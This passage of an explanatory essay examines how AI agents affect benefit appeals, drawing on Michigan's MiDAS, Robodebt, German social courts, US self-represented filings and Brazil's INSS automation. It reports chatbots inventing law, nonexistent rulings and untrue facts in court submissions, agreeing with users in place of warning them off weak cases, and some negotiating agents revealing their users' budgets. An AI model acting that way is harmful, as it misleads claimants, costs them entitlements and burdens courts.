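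A claimant wrongly found to have committed fraud could still owe money. The agency said most people in the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. It had an interest in describing its mistakes that way. If the agency was right, many successful appeals would have removed the penalty but left an ordinary debt.

### What an agent could have fixed

Teddy Broe, one of the claimants in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), missed his notices because the agency sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. An agent with his login could have read them, but only if he had left it running after the benefits stopped. For some claimants that could have meant years, because MiDAS judged claims dating back to 2007.

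The agency would also have had to allow the agent to access the account. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, recommends that organisations refuse customers' agents that are not registered. Registration would give the customer a verifiable record of the agent's actions, which would help in a dispute about whether a reply arrived. If the agency followed this recommendation, anyone whose agent was not registered would have to check the account themselves.

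Some people answered and were accused anyway. Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a filing system that MiDAS could not read. Robert Kester accurately reported that he quit his job, but MiDAS still accused him of fraud. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation reprinted by Government Technology, describes both cases and reports signs that the agency had lost or corrupted records while moving them from its old mainframe. An AI agent could have kept dated copies of everything its user sent, though it could not have repaired the agency's records. Claimants who had such copies used them to disprove the allegations at hearings.

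Copies would also have helped against wage averaging, a mistake that Michigan shared with Robodebt. State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) explains 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had handled. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this. Another 22.5% depended on information that arrived after the decision, or that the agency obtained only when it contacted the claimant. The claimant's agent could have sent much of that information on time. It could also have answered the averaging with payslips, if the claimant still had them. The agency itself often struggled to get weekly figures from employers.

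Making an unfair demand easy to meet risks leaving it unquestioned. If nearly everyone had answered Robodebt's letters with payslips, officials would have had even less reason to ask whether collecting that evidence was the department's job.

Missing reasons are harder for an agent to deal with. It can request the file and point out that the letter gives no explanation, but it cannot rebut an unstated ground. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that agencies could offer an AI system that explains their decisions and tells claimants which evidence would strengthen an appeal. The explanation would have to reflect the real reasons, not a justification invented afterwards to discourage appeals. The system would not recommend whether to appeal, to avoid practising law without a licence. In Michigan, most people needed that recommendation. An independent agent might be more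 likely to give it, although the same licensing rules could apply.

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested online and on time, as a good agent would have done. The following June, with the protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. It cleared him in September and later returned the money. A better-written protest would probably not have stopped the agency from taking the refund, but a different rule could have. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia neither start nor continue recovery while someone disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows it. Under such a rule, an agent could hold off recovery just by filing a dispute, but people with hopeless cases would also have a reason to file.

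Agents would have been least useful to Dutch parents before October 2019, while the highest court still accepted the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law. An agent that predicted outcomes accurately from past rulings would have advised many of these parents not to appeal. An agent less bound by precedent might have relied on the few lower-court judges who had departed from that reading. But thousands of lost appeals would have given the tax office thousands more rulings to cite.

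### More appeals, same tribunal

Even when appeals work, somebody has to hear them. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the problem.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and 20,000 are wrong. Without agents, 5% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, as do 1% of the other 80,000. Reviewers correct 90% of the errors that reach them. With agents, 60% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, as do 10% of the rest. But the tribunal can hear only 3,000 cases a year, and it takes them in random order.

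| | Without agents | With agents, if the tribunal hears every appeal | With agents, first year at 3,000 hearings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals from people with a wrong decision | 1,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Appeals from everyone else | 800 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals heard | 1,800 | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors corrected | 900 | 10,800 | 1,620 |
| Errors left standing | 19,100 | 9,200 | 18,380 |

With unlimited hearings, agents would increase the number of corrections twelvefold. If the tribunal can hold only 3,000 hearings a year, corrections in the first year rise only from 900 to 1,620, and clearing the queue takes almost seven years, assuming nobody else appeals in the meantime. If the agency makes another 100,000 similar decisions every year, the queue grows by 17,000 a year.

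Some people would be worse off with agents. Without agents, the tribunal hears all 1,000 wronged people who appeal and corrects 900 of their cases within the year. With agents, those same 1,000 people are in a queue of 20,000, and the tribunal hears only 15% of the queue in the first year. It reaches about 150 of the 1,000 and corrects 135 of their cases.

The delay in this example comes mainly from the tribunal having too few hearings, not from weak appeals. With agents, 60% of the appeals are justified, slightly more than the 56% without them. If agents also made each case longer, the tribunal might manage fewer than 3,000 hearings, and Schmitz and colleagues point out that limiting the number of requests is unlikely to help with greater complexity.

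If all 20,000 errors have the same cause, one correction to the system could help everyone wronged, including the 8,000 who don't appeal even with an agent. If the errors are unrelated, individual appeals matter much more.

Michigan's actual figures show a similar contrast between appeals and agency review. Its backlog of appeals waiting for a judge, which included other cases besides fraud, peaked at over 26,000 in April 2015, before claimants had AI agents. If 60% of the fraud findings had been appealed, judges would have faced about 40,000 fraud cases instead of roughly 5,000. The agency itself reviewed 62,784 cases by August 2017 without waiting for anyone to appeal.

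### Could agents expose the pattern?

Correcting a systemic error starts with noticing that many cases share it, which agents could do and a claimant working alone cannot. If a thousand people in the Arkansas care programme had shared their assessments with one service, it could have compared people with similar needs and found that those with cerebral palsy were getting fewer hours than expected. In Michigan, even a hundred shared results would have shown claimants that judges rarely upheld a fraud finding.

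People have already pooled cases without AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which classifies the people and groups who challenge AI systems, lists Arkansas among the cases in which affected individuals gained resources, scale and leverage by working with a public-interest group. In Michigan, a claimants' advocate named Steve Gray helped expose MiDAS. The governor appointed him in June 2019 to run the unemployment agency, Bridge Michigan reports.

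In 431 Australian cases from 2016 onwards, the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, The Canberra Times reports. Another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the law that might have made it unlawful. The department had all these decisions, but each claimant knew only about their own. If confidentiality rules had allowed it, a service that pooled its users' decisions could have revealed that the tribunal was divided on averaging long before the Royal Commission did.

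The department's staff did not keep up with the tribunal's decisions. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, testified that 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions each year, according to The New Daily. That is about 33 decisions per employee, although her staff had other work. A language model could now quickly sort the decisions by issue, so an agency would find it hard to use this excuse again.

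But information alone did not stop Robodebt, and Michigan also had warnings. In April 2014 a judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS for a false fraud finding. Others soon made similar criticisms, yet the software kept deciding fraud cases on its own for more than 15 months. Claimants' agents would have led to more of these rulings, and earlier, but nothing obliged the agency to act on them.

Evidence of a pattern is more useful when it reaches someone outside the agency. In 2018 Terry Carney, the tribunal member who had ruled against averaging, published an article about why it was unlawful. The article and another tribunal decision prompted the social services department to seek the outside legal advice that it then left in draft. In Michigan, Congressman Sander Levin requested the inquiry that led to the 93% figure and called for a review of every case.

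Claimants can also use shared evidence to seek a remedy in court, but an agent cannot change the rules on access to the courts. Bauserman started a class action in September 2015. Four years later, the Michigan Supreme Court limited it to people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. This cut the group from an estimated 40,000 to 8,205, according to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. In 2022 the court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

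People who qualified were due more than the agency had wrongly demanded from them, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Yet only 3,206 of the 8,205 who qualified filed a claim. An agent could easily have helped them with the claim form. It could also have warned people early that they might lose their right to sue, although the courts took until 2019 to settle when the six-month limit began.

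A separate federal lawsuit over MiDAS achieved almost nothing, although the same evidence of a faulty system led to a settlement for thousands of people in another court. The federal judge refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, which left only four individual plaintiffs. In 2023 the appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that these procedures were unlawful.

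Who runs the pool also matters. The supplier of a general chatbot may see the letter a user pastes in but never learn how the case ended. A firm that takes a share of each award has a reason to keep a winning argument to itself. A charity would normally want to publish it, but needs money and permission to use its clients' files. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian government consider the public-interest work of community legal centres when it next reviewed their funding.

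### Quiet settlements

An agency that expects to lose can give the claimant what they want before a judge rules. The claimant is paid sooner, but other claimants have no ruling to use. Robodebt's managers did this deliberately in Madeleine Masterton's case. In Michigan, the agency cleared Bauserman three weeks after he sued. The court did not explain the timing, and his protest had been pending for months, so it may be a coincidence.

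Agencies can also offer less than a claimant is due. A disabled British woman known as K had appealed to a tribunal over her PIP award when the DWP phoned her from a withheld number. The caller offered her slightly more money, gave her an hour to decide and told her that "tribunals are not very nice to go to". She accepted before she could speak to her mother, who handled her finances. Nobody had told her that she could take the money and still appeal. Public Law Project's *DWP to stop cold calling disabled people to make low benefit offers* draws on evidence gathered over many months and describes similar calls to other claimants.

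The DWP often changed its decision before an appeal reached a hearing. A contributor to Rightsnet, a forum for welfare advisers, cited official figures showing that this happened in about a third of successful appeals against PIP decisions made between April and June 2019. The figures don't show how many of the DWP's new offers were too low.

An agent would have helped K, because an hour is plenty of time for software to compare an offer with the rules and explain that she could accept it without giving up her appeal. If many claimants had such help, lowball offers would probably work less often.

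Agents would help much less to expose errors when the agency offers a claimant the full amount. An agent that works for one claimant should normally advise her to accept, since she would gain nothing from a hearing. If the agency made such an offer to everyone who appealed with a strong case, it could keep applying the faulty rule to people who never appealed. Easier appeals might make this approach more attractive, because the agency would face more cases it expected to lose.

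Pooling could expose this practice if the shared record included concessions as well as rulings. If an agency conceded 50 cases that raised the same argument and never let a tribunal decide one, its lawyers could hardly be confident about the rule. But to get a ruling, somebody would still have to bring a case that the agency could not end by paying one person.

K challenged the DWP's practice itself in the High Court, with no prospect of a payout. The day before the hearing in July 2021, after more than a year of dispute, the DWP agreed to change its policy. This was also a settlement, but it was public and applied to other claimants. According to *Latest offers*, a guide from the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the DWP's amended guidance requires officials to tell claimants about their appeal rights before they accept an offer. A report published by Disability Rights UK (2023)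 found that officials were not following the guidance. It also found too little data to hold the DWP to account, and called for figures comparing the DWP's revised awards with what tribunals gave the people who appealed again.

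## What happens to appeals when AI makes them almost free to file?

Germany's social courts hear disputes over nearly every kind of welfare benefit, from basic income support to pensions and wheelchairs. Claimants don't need a lawyer and pay no court fees, although there are plans to introduce a fee. For many people the main obstacle was therefore the writing, which a free chatbot can now do.

Most disputes start with an objection, the German form of internal review. Jobcentres, which pay basic income support to people of working age, received about half a million objections in 2025. A claimant who loses can sue in the social court. Lawsuits often take more than a year, so a person who can't pay the rent in the meantime can also apply for an urgent temporary order.

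The Sozialgericht Duisburg, the social court for about 2.3 million people in and around Duisburg and Essen, explains the difference in its annual report for 2025. In a lawsuit, the judge must be practically certain that the claimant is entitled to the benefit. In an urgent case, the claimant need only be more likely entitled than not, but must also show that the matter cannot wait.

### A jump in urgent cases

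The court in Duisburg received 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, up from 705 in 2024, with the surge beginning in the second half of 2025. Lawsuits rose by only 10%. The court largely attributes the rise in urgent applications to AI. Its judges noticed that many applicants had no lawyer and that such people increasingly used free AI tools to write to the court. But the court doesn't say how many applications were written with AI, and Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* reports that the courts' statistics do not yet record them.

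The increase also started from an unusually low level. The Duisburg court received 1,273 urgent applications about basic income support in 2016, only 503 in 2024, and 728 in 2025. AI may have helped end a long decline, but the court received more of these cases before chatbots existed.

Other courts report much the same. A survey by a German judges' journal, cited by Walsroder Zeitung, found that lawsuits rose by 10% and urgent cases by 47% in 2025. The increase then accelerated. In the state of Hesse, the seven social courts received 46% more new cases in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026). Urgent cases made up 23% of them, up from an average of 15% in 2025.

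*Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports the most recent national figures, which cover disputes with jobcentres and come from two welfare groups and a lawyers' association. Objections were 31% higher in January to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025, lawsuits were about 19% higher, and urgent cases were 125% higher. Urgent cases increased in all 16 states and more than doubled in 12. *Streit ums Bürgergeld* (Piekarz, 2026) points out that there had been more urgent cases by the end of July than in all of 2025.

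In August, Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, warned that the surge in AI-assisted urgent cases could block the justice system. The headline of her interview with Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, refers to AI-written submissions "that lead to nothing".

### How much of the German increase is due to AI?

Welfare groups have a different explanation. Danielmeier (2026), in *Erstes Halbjahr 2026*, reports that claimants' supporters see the urgent cases as a sign of how desperate people are. Helena Steinhaus of Sanktionsfrei, one of the groups behind the national figures, says jobcentres have become much harsher. The Hessian court's president also mentions the weak economy and the cost of living before he mentions AI.

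Stricter benefit rules can explain only some of the rise in disputes, because the main reform of basic income support took effect on 1 July 2026, after the 2025 increase and after six of the seven months in the national figures. The reform will probably cause more disputes from now on. Jobcentres may have become stricter before the law changed, but the evidence comes mostly from advocates' own cases.

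Claimants also struggle to find lawyers. The number of specialists in social law has been falling for years, and a welfare adviser quoted by Sell says the state pays a lawyer who helps a poor client €42 for advice and €102 for handling an objection. This gradual decline can't by itself explain a jump that began in mid-2025, but it does help explain why people turned to AI, a connection the Hessisches Landessozialgericht also makes.

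Some of the new cases have purely local causes. Urgent cases about social assistance doubled in Duisburg in 2025, and some of them arose because a regional authority had changed how it approves assistants for children at nursery.

The differences between types of case suggest that easier writing explains only part of the increase in disputes. A chatbot can write about an accident at work as easily as about rent. Yet disputes over accident insurance stayed flat in Duisburg and Hesse in 2025, while disputes over basic income support rose by 42% in Hesse. People injured at work may find lawyers more easily, or may have had no more to complain about than before.

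In Duisburg, urgent applications about basic income support rose by 45%, but lawsuits about it rose by only 1%. If AI had only made writing easier, lawsuits should also have risen noticeably. Financial distress could explain why people chose the faster route, and so could bad advice from chatbots. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, reports that chatbots sometimes recommend applying for an urgent order before the person has asked the jobcentre for the benefit.

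AI probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise in urgent cases, because so many courts saw the same change at about the same time and judges could see signs of AI in the writing. The figures don't show how large that part is. The evidence from elsewhere in Europe is weaker. British benefit appeals and objections to Dutch municipalities have also increased, but Loosemore and TNO do not separate the effect of AI from other causes.

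### People without lawyers in American courts

Researchers have studied the question most closely in US federal courts, although most cases there are not appeals of agency decisions. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. For nearly two decades, people without lawyers brought about 11% of the cases. Their share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. They brought 41,490 cases in 2025, 79% more than the average before 2023.

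The number of cases with lawyers on both sides hardly changed, so most of the extra cases probably came from people who would not otherwise have sued. The increase was largest in areas where people had often represented themselves before, such as civil rights and foreclosure. There was almost no increase in patent and securities cases, where producing a document is only a small part of the work.

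Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Some of these complaints were by lawyers, and the archive they came from contains too few by people without a lawyer, so the 18% is not an estimate of the share of self-represented people who use AI. That share may well be higher.

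The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone in the country got access to the same chatbots at once, which left no comparable group without them. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that they still went further than their data allow. It makes three main objections:

- **The economy.** Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. Filings by people without lawyers also rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before chatbots.
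- **Weaker federal enforcement.** In 2025 the government dropped or scaled back much of its work on consumer protection and civil rights, so more people had to sue for themselves.
- **The detector.** Such tools can miss AI text that somebody has paraphrased, and they wrongly flag people who are not native English speakers more often.

The number of self-represented plaintiffs almost doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. This weakens the debt argument, because people who get sued over debts are defendants. Hardship could still lead more people to sue. Weaker enforcement may well have added cases in 2025, but it came too late to explain the rise in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September.

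The detector's single false alarm in 800 older complaints is good evidence that it works on ordinary legal writing, but weaker evidence that it works on complaints by people without lawyers, because the archive holds few of them. Even a perfect detector could show only who used AI, and a person who used it might have sued anyway. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts makes this point in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* ("pro se" means without a lawyer). He adds that nobody has yet shown how many cases would not exist without AI.

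*The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson's study of about 2.8 million federal filings, found a similar overall rise, but the self-represented share of Social Security cases fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. This is the most relevant American result for benefits. In these cases, a judge reviews a decision the agency has already made, so the claimant has to find a legal error in an existing file. Shah and Levy list benefit appeals among the categories with the largest increases, but they also class Social Security reviews with the complex cases, where the self-represented share barely changed.

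All these figures are about courts. A federal lawsuit costs $405 to file and must meet strict rules, whereas an objection to a benefits agency can be a one-page letter. The best available evidence from inside agencies is the 31% rise in objections to German jobcentres, which is much smaller than the rise in urgent court cases.

### What the judges have to read

German judges complain at least as much about the length of submissions as about their number. The Walsroder Zeitung reports that applications often run to 20 pages or more. Judges have to read every page because the one fact that matters may be anywhere in the document.

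Judges in Duisburg regularly see AI-written submissions with arguments that sound convincing but rest on invented law or nonexistent rulings. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht reports that even the facts are often untrue. When its judges write back with a question, they may have to send several reminders before they get a reply, and then receive another long AI-written submission with new errors. Some claimants trust a chatbot's output on the law more than the court's explanation.

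Such mistakes can cost claimants money. The judges' association reports that chatbots often draft an urgent application for unemployment benefit without mentioning that the person must first register as unemployed. A well-written application can't replace registration, and the claimant may learn of this requirement only from the judge.

Both courts describe the cases that caused them trouble, so a claimant who used AI to write one clear page, and checked it, would probably not appear in their accounts. The judges' association also says that AI can help people who struggle with German to describe their situation, and the Duisburg court accepts that people use it to overcome language barriers and the shortage of specialist lawyers.

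In the United States, Shah and Levy measured the extra work by counting docket entries, which record each motion, reply and order in a case. In the second quarter of 2025, cases with a self-represented party averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5, so claimants without lawyers account for only part of the additional paperwork.

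### Do the appeals succeed?

Many objections to jobcentre decisions are justified. According to the welfare groups, between a quarter and a third of the objections closed in 2025 led to a full or partial correction. Of the successful objections, 51% succeeded because the agency had made a mistake or omission. If jobcentres closed about as many objections as they received, they corrected roughly 125,000 to 167,000 decisions in a year, including about 64,000 to 85,000 because of their own errors.

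Some of the decisions that nobody challenged presumably also contained errors, and AI could help people find them. But the success rates cover all objections, not just those written with AI. They also don't show whether the additional objections in 2026 were as good as the objections in 2025.

Success in court is harder to measure. The welfare groups say that about a third of lawsuits against jobcentres succeeded at least partly. In Duisburg the figure for basic income support was 17%, and the average for its state was 19.5%. The gap may exist partly because the sources define success differently, since many cases end without a ruling. In Hesse, for example, judges decided only 22% of lawsuits. Claimants won 10% of these outright and another 6% in part. Many of the other cases ended because the agency gave in, the two sides settled or the claimant withdrew.

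Judges in Hesse issued an order in 53% of urgent cases, and claimants won at least in part in 16% of those orders. The 16% success rate is low, but Hesse does not give comparable figures for earlier years or for applications written without AI, so the rate does not show whether AI has brought in weaker cases.

The American studies get closer to an answer. Recent cases that have already finished are mostly quick ones, and quick cases often end in dismissal, so comparing finished cases would exaggerate the dismissal rate among recent ones. Shah and Levy therefore looked only at cases they could follow for at least 180 days, and compared what had happened by then.

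| How cases by people without lawyers ended within 180 days | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

Settlements became a slightly larger share of cases, which suggests that AI did not mainly encourage hopeless ones. Because there were many more cases, the number of settlements per quarter rose from about 390 to more than 900. The data do not include the settlement terms, so some people who settled may have received very little.

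Cohen-Sasson's findings on complaints that look AI-written are less encouraging. He examined 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, mostly about civil rights and federal statutes. He scored each one on how uniform its sentences were, how varied its vocabulary was, and how often it used words typical of AI. Among the freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, those whose scores suggested AI writing contained more legal citations, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest.

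That difference may be overstated. AI writing became more common each year, so the flagged complaints are newer on average, and new cases that have already ended are more likely to be quick dismissals. Cohen-Sasson warns about unfinished cases but, unlike Shah and Levy, does not use a fixed window. When a judgment named a clear winner, the flagged complaints won 6.4% of the time, against 8.4% for the others. But only 47 flagged complaints got that far and about three won, so the gap is not statistically significant.

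A real difference would not be surprising. Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that AI removes two filters on weak cases. The effort of drafting used to discourage people from filing them, and a lawyer might have advised against suing, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user.

AI can also spoil a good case. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, described an opponent who represented herself and filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, probably written with AI. The court struck most of them out and then dismissed the case. He believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer. Nan Zhong, who is suing four universities over his son's rejection, has done better with AI. After about 80 lawyers and legal organisations had failed to take the case, he used AI to draft it, and he has partly defeated an attempt to have one of the suits dismissed. He is a software manager, though,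 and probably better than most people at checking what a chatbot writes.

American cases brought without a lawyer have not become clearly weaker on average, although those that most visibly rely on AI may do somewhat worse. It is not known whether this is also true of benefit appeals. Someone challenging a jobcentre's decision often only needs to point out a wrong rent figure, which is much easier than proving discrimination in federal court.

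### Are claimants waiting longer?

In Duisburg, the surge had not lengthened the average wait by the end of 2025.

| Sozialgericht Duisburg | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New lawsuits | 8,865 | 9,770 |
| New urgent applications | 705 | 1,080 |
| Judges, counted as full-time posts | 31.3 | 29.4 |
| Cases completed | 11,275 | 10,375 |
| Judgments in lawsuits | 636 | 574 |
| Orders in urgent cases | 246 | 387 |
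| Cases pending at the end of the year | 10,831 | 11,305 |
| Average length of a lawsuit | 14.8 months | 13.65 months |
| Average length of an urgent case | 1.6 months | 1.65 months |

The court completed 8% fewer cases in 2025, mostly because it had 6% fewer judges. The number of cases completed per judge fell by only about 2%, so the extra reading can explain only a small part of the decline.

The average length of a lawsuit is a slow indicator because it covers only finished cases, and most lawsuits filed during the surge in autumn 2025 were presumably still open at the end of the year. The numbers of judgments and orders give an earlier hint of trouble. Judges issued 141 more urgent orders and 62 fewer judgments than in 2024. Urgent cases have to come first, so people with ordinary lawsuits, such as those over a disability assessment or a pension, may have to wait longer. The fall in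 judgments could also be due to the shortage of judges.

Hessian courts completed 8% more cases in 2025 with the same 82 judicial posts. On average, urgent cases took 1.2 months, down from 1.5, while lawsuits took 20.7 months, up from 20. This performance will be hard to sustain because the courts completed about 5,000 cases a quarter in 2025 but received 6,138 in the first quarter of 2026. At those rates, their backlog of about 26,000 cases would grow by more than 1,100 a quarter.

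American federal courts have also avoided longer delays so far. Self-represented cases were about as likely to end within 180 days as before the pandemic, even though they generated far more paperwork. Judges and clerks may be working harder, or spending less time on each document. If they are spending less time, they would be more likely to miss a good argument even though claimants waited no longer, and none of these statistics would show this.

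## What happens when the agency's AI and the claimant's AI respond to each other?

A judge in Duisburg who receives 20 pages of AI-written argument still has to read them. A benefits agency could have software read them instead, and claimants' agents might then start writing for the software. Four effects could follow:

- **Escalation.** Each side uses more AI because the other side does.
- **Lost information.** Polished text no longer helps anyone tell strong cases from weak ones.
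- **Shared error.** Both sides rely on similar models that misread the same rule, so nobody objects.
- **Unequal strength.** The better agent wins, even if it has the worse case.

The evidence so far comes from services where each side uses AI for part of the process, and from experiments in other settings. The closest government case is Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS).

### Automatic refusals in Brazil

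INSS pays pensions, maternity pay and other benefits to about 37 million people and receives more than 700,000 applications a month. It began automating decisions in 2017 to shorten its queues. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) reports that software decided 2% of applications in January 2021 and 45% in December 2022.

The software checks each application against the law and a national register of jobs and contributions. In 2021, auditors found that more than 24 million personal entries in the register were incomplete, invalid or inconsistent. If an employer never recorded when a job ended, the claimant may get a refusal. INSS often didn't include the register extract with the refusal, so the claimant couldn't see what was wrong.

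In 2022 the software refused more than 800,000 applications, about 60% of those it decided. That was an increase of over 300% on the year before. Claimants appealed 200,009 of that year's refusals to the Social Security Appeals Board, 50,464 of them automatic. On these figures, people appealed about 6% of the automatic refusals and 7% of the refusals by staff. Automation doesn't seem to have made people more likely to appeal a refusal, but it produced many more refusals that people could appeal.

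Nearly all these claimants acted without a chatbot, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. If AI agents had raised the appeal rate for automatic refusals to 30%, the board would have received 240,000 appeals against those refusals alone, more than it received in total that year.

Some claimants went to court instead and had to pay legal fees if they didn't qualify for a public defender. Brazil's comptroller general warned in 2023 that automatic refusals were creating work for public defenders, prosecutors and courts, but the appeal figures don't show how many lawsuits the refusals caused. Since Brazil's courts also triage cases with AI, a claim could go from INSS's software to a lawsuit drafted by a chatbot and then to a court's triage system. No study appears to follow claims through all three stages.

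### Escalation

Suppose an agency's software gives low scores to disability claims that don't describe the claimant's ordinary day. Claimants' AI agents learn to include this description in every claim. Nearly all claims now pass, so the agency adds a check for stock phrases, and the agents vary their wording. Each step is reasonable for the side that takes it, but the claims are now longer and the agency knows no more than before about who is ill.

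INSS's sickness benefit has gone through some of these steps. For benefits of up to 180 days, people can upload a doctor's certificate to a service called Atestmed instead of seeing a medical examiner. INSS received more than 1.6 million such requests in 2023 and rejected 46% of them for not meeting its rules, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *INSS utiliza inteligência artificial para combater fraudes em atestados médicos* (2024). In January 2024, INSS introduced software to check the doctor's name, signature and registration number, and where the file was sent from. It also keeps millions of the certificates in a database, which it uses to compare information about the doctors who signed them, as Jornal do Tocantins' *INSS vai permitir pedido de auxílio-doença em agência dos Correios* reports.

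Schmitz and colleagues found both AI-generated certificates and AI tools to detect them. By July 2026, INSS had a new version of Atestmed designed to make remote assessment more rigorous, according to Correio da Manhã (2026).

The evidence doesn't show that forgers were responding to the software, though the case looks like escalation. A forger would include a doctor's name and registration number even if a person were checking the certificate. Schmitz and colleagues also classify the Brazilian case as a change in the complexity of requests, not in their number.

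In mid-2026 INSS approved 60% to 65% of Atestmed requests, which the ministry says is close to the rate for in-person examinations, so there is no clear spiral of refusals either. But one examiner had refused more than 90% of the requests he assessed, spending less than five minutes on each. Some of the worst treatment of claimants in this partly automated system may therefore have come from a human examiner.

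### Lost information

When the style of a document no longer helps an agency judge a case, the agency may try to find out whether AI wrote the document, but this is a poor substitute. Suppose 1,000 people submit medical certificates, 20 of which are forged, and a detector catches 90% of the forgeries but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine certificates. It would flag 18 forgeries and 49 genuine certificates, so almost three quarters of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, but any detector has this problem when forgeries are rare. Honest doctors may also use AI to write certificates, so a detector could correctly identify AI writing and still flag a genuine certificate.

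Information can also be lost when one agent lengthens a text and another shortens it. Suppose a claimant tells her agent that she can cook, but that she has twice left the gas on this month. Her agent turns this into six pages about her condition, and the agency's agent reduces them to a paragraph saying that she "can prepare meals with some difficulty". The paragraph omits the gas, which matters most to whether she cooks safely, so she would have done better to send her own two sentences.

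### Shared error

The application for maternity pay in Brazil included a yes-or-no question about whether the applicant had left work. Anyone who answered no was automatically refused. According to the comptroller general's audit, applicants could easily take the question to mean leaving work for good. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, and software made 86% of them. The auditors thought applicants wouldn't have made this mistake if a member of staff had helped them.

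A claimant's agent might have helped, but only if it read the question more accurately than the applicants did. If it also took "leave" to mean resignation, it would answer no for a mother who planned to return to her job. If she then asked the same agent whether to appeal the refusal, it could tell her the decision was correct.

If the agency's AI and the claimant's AI each misread a rule in 10% of cases and their errors were independent, both would misread it in only 1% of cases. Two copies of the same model might both misread it in nearly 10%, so the agency would receive few objections and could easily conclude that its decisions were accurate. In Britain, Claude models already power the government's chat assistant, and some people presumably use Claude at home to check its answers too.

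No published experiment seems to have tested how an agency's AI and a claimant's AI respond to each other in a benefits office. The nearest evidence is an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), in which groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between options so that the group could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups every agent's instructions contained the same number, and in others each agent had a different one. Groups running a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs with different numbers and 5.12 with the same number. For Gemini, the averages were 7.25 and 5.50.

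Across all groups, the agents chose each option about equally often in both conditions. When they received the same number, they were more likely to make the same choice at the same time. This supports the general idea that identical inputs can make agents fail together. But these agents did better by choosing differently from one another, whereas two agents reading a benefit rule should both reach the right answer. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it received, so varying the input doesn't always help.

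### Unequal strength

Two people with the same illness apply for PIP. One pays for an agent that asks her about each task, notices that she has left out her falls and finds the hospital letter that mentions them. The other uses a free chatbot, which writes a fluent but general account. Only the first claimant gets the award. Her agent gave the agency more of the facts, so the decision in her case may well be correct, but the other claimant was just as entitled to the award.

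Most experiments on unequal agents concern bargaining. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had nine models negotiate as buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and homes, and compared pairs of equally strong agents with pairs in which one agent was weaker. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than strong ones, while weak sellers got 7% to 14% less. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked and paid more than the list price.

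Those models are now outdated, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer ones and real goods. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude ask what they wanted to buy and sell. The employees' agents then traded without consulting them. The company ran four parallel markets, and in two of them each person had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model.

For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than the weaker model, which are large differences given a median price of $12. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed run and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so people with a weak agent couldn't make up for it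 with tougher instructions.

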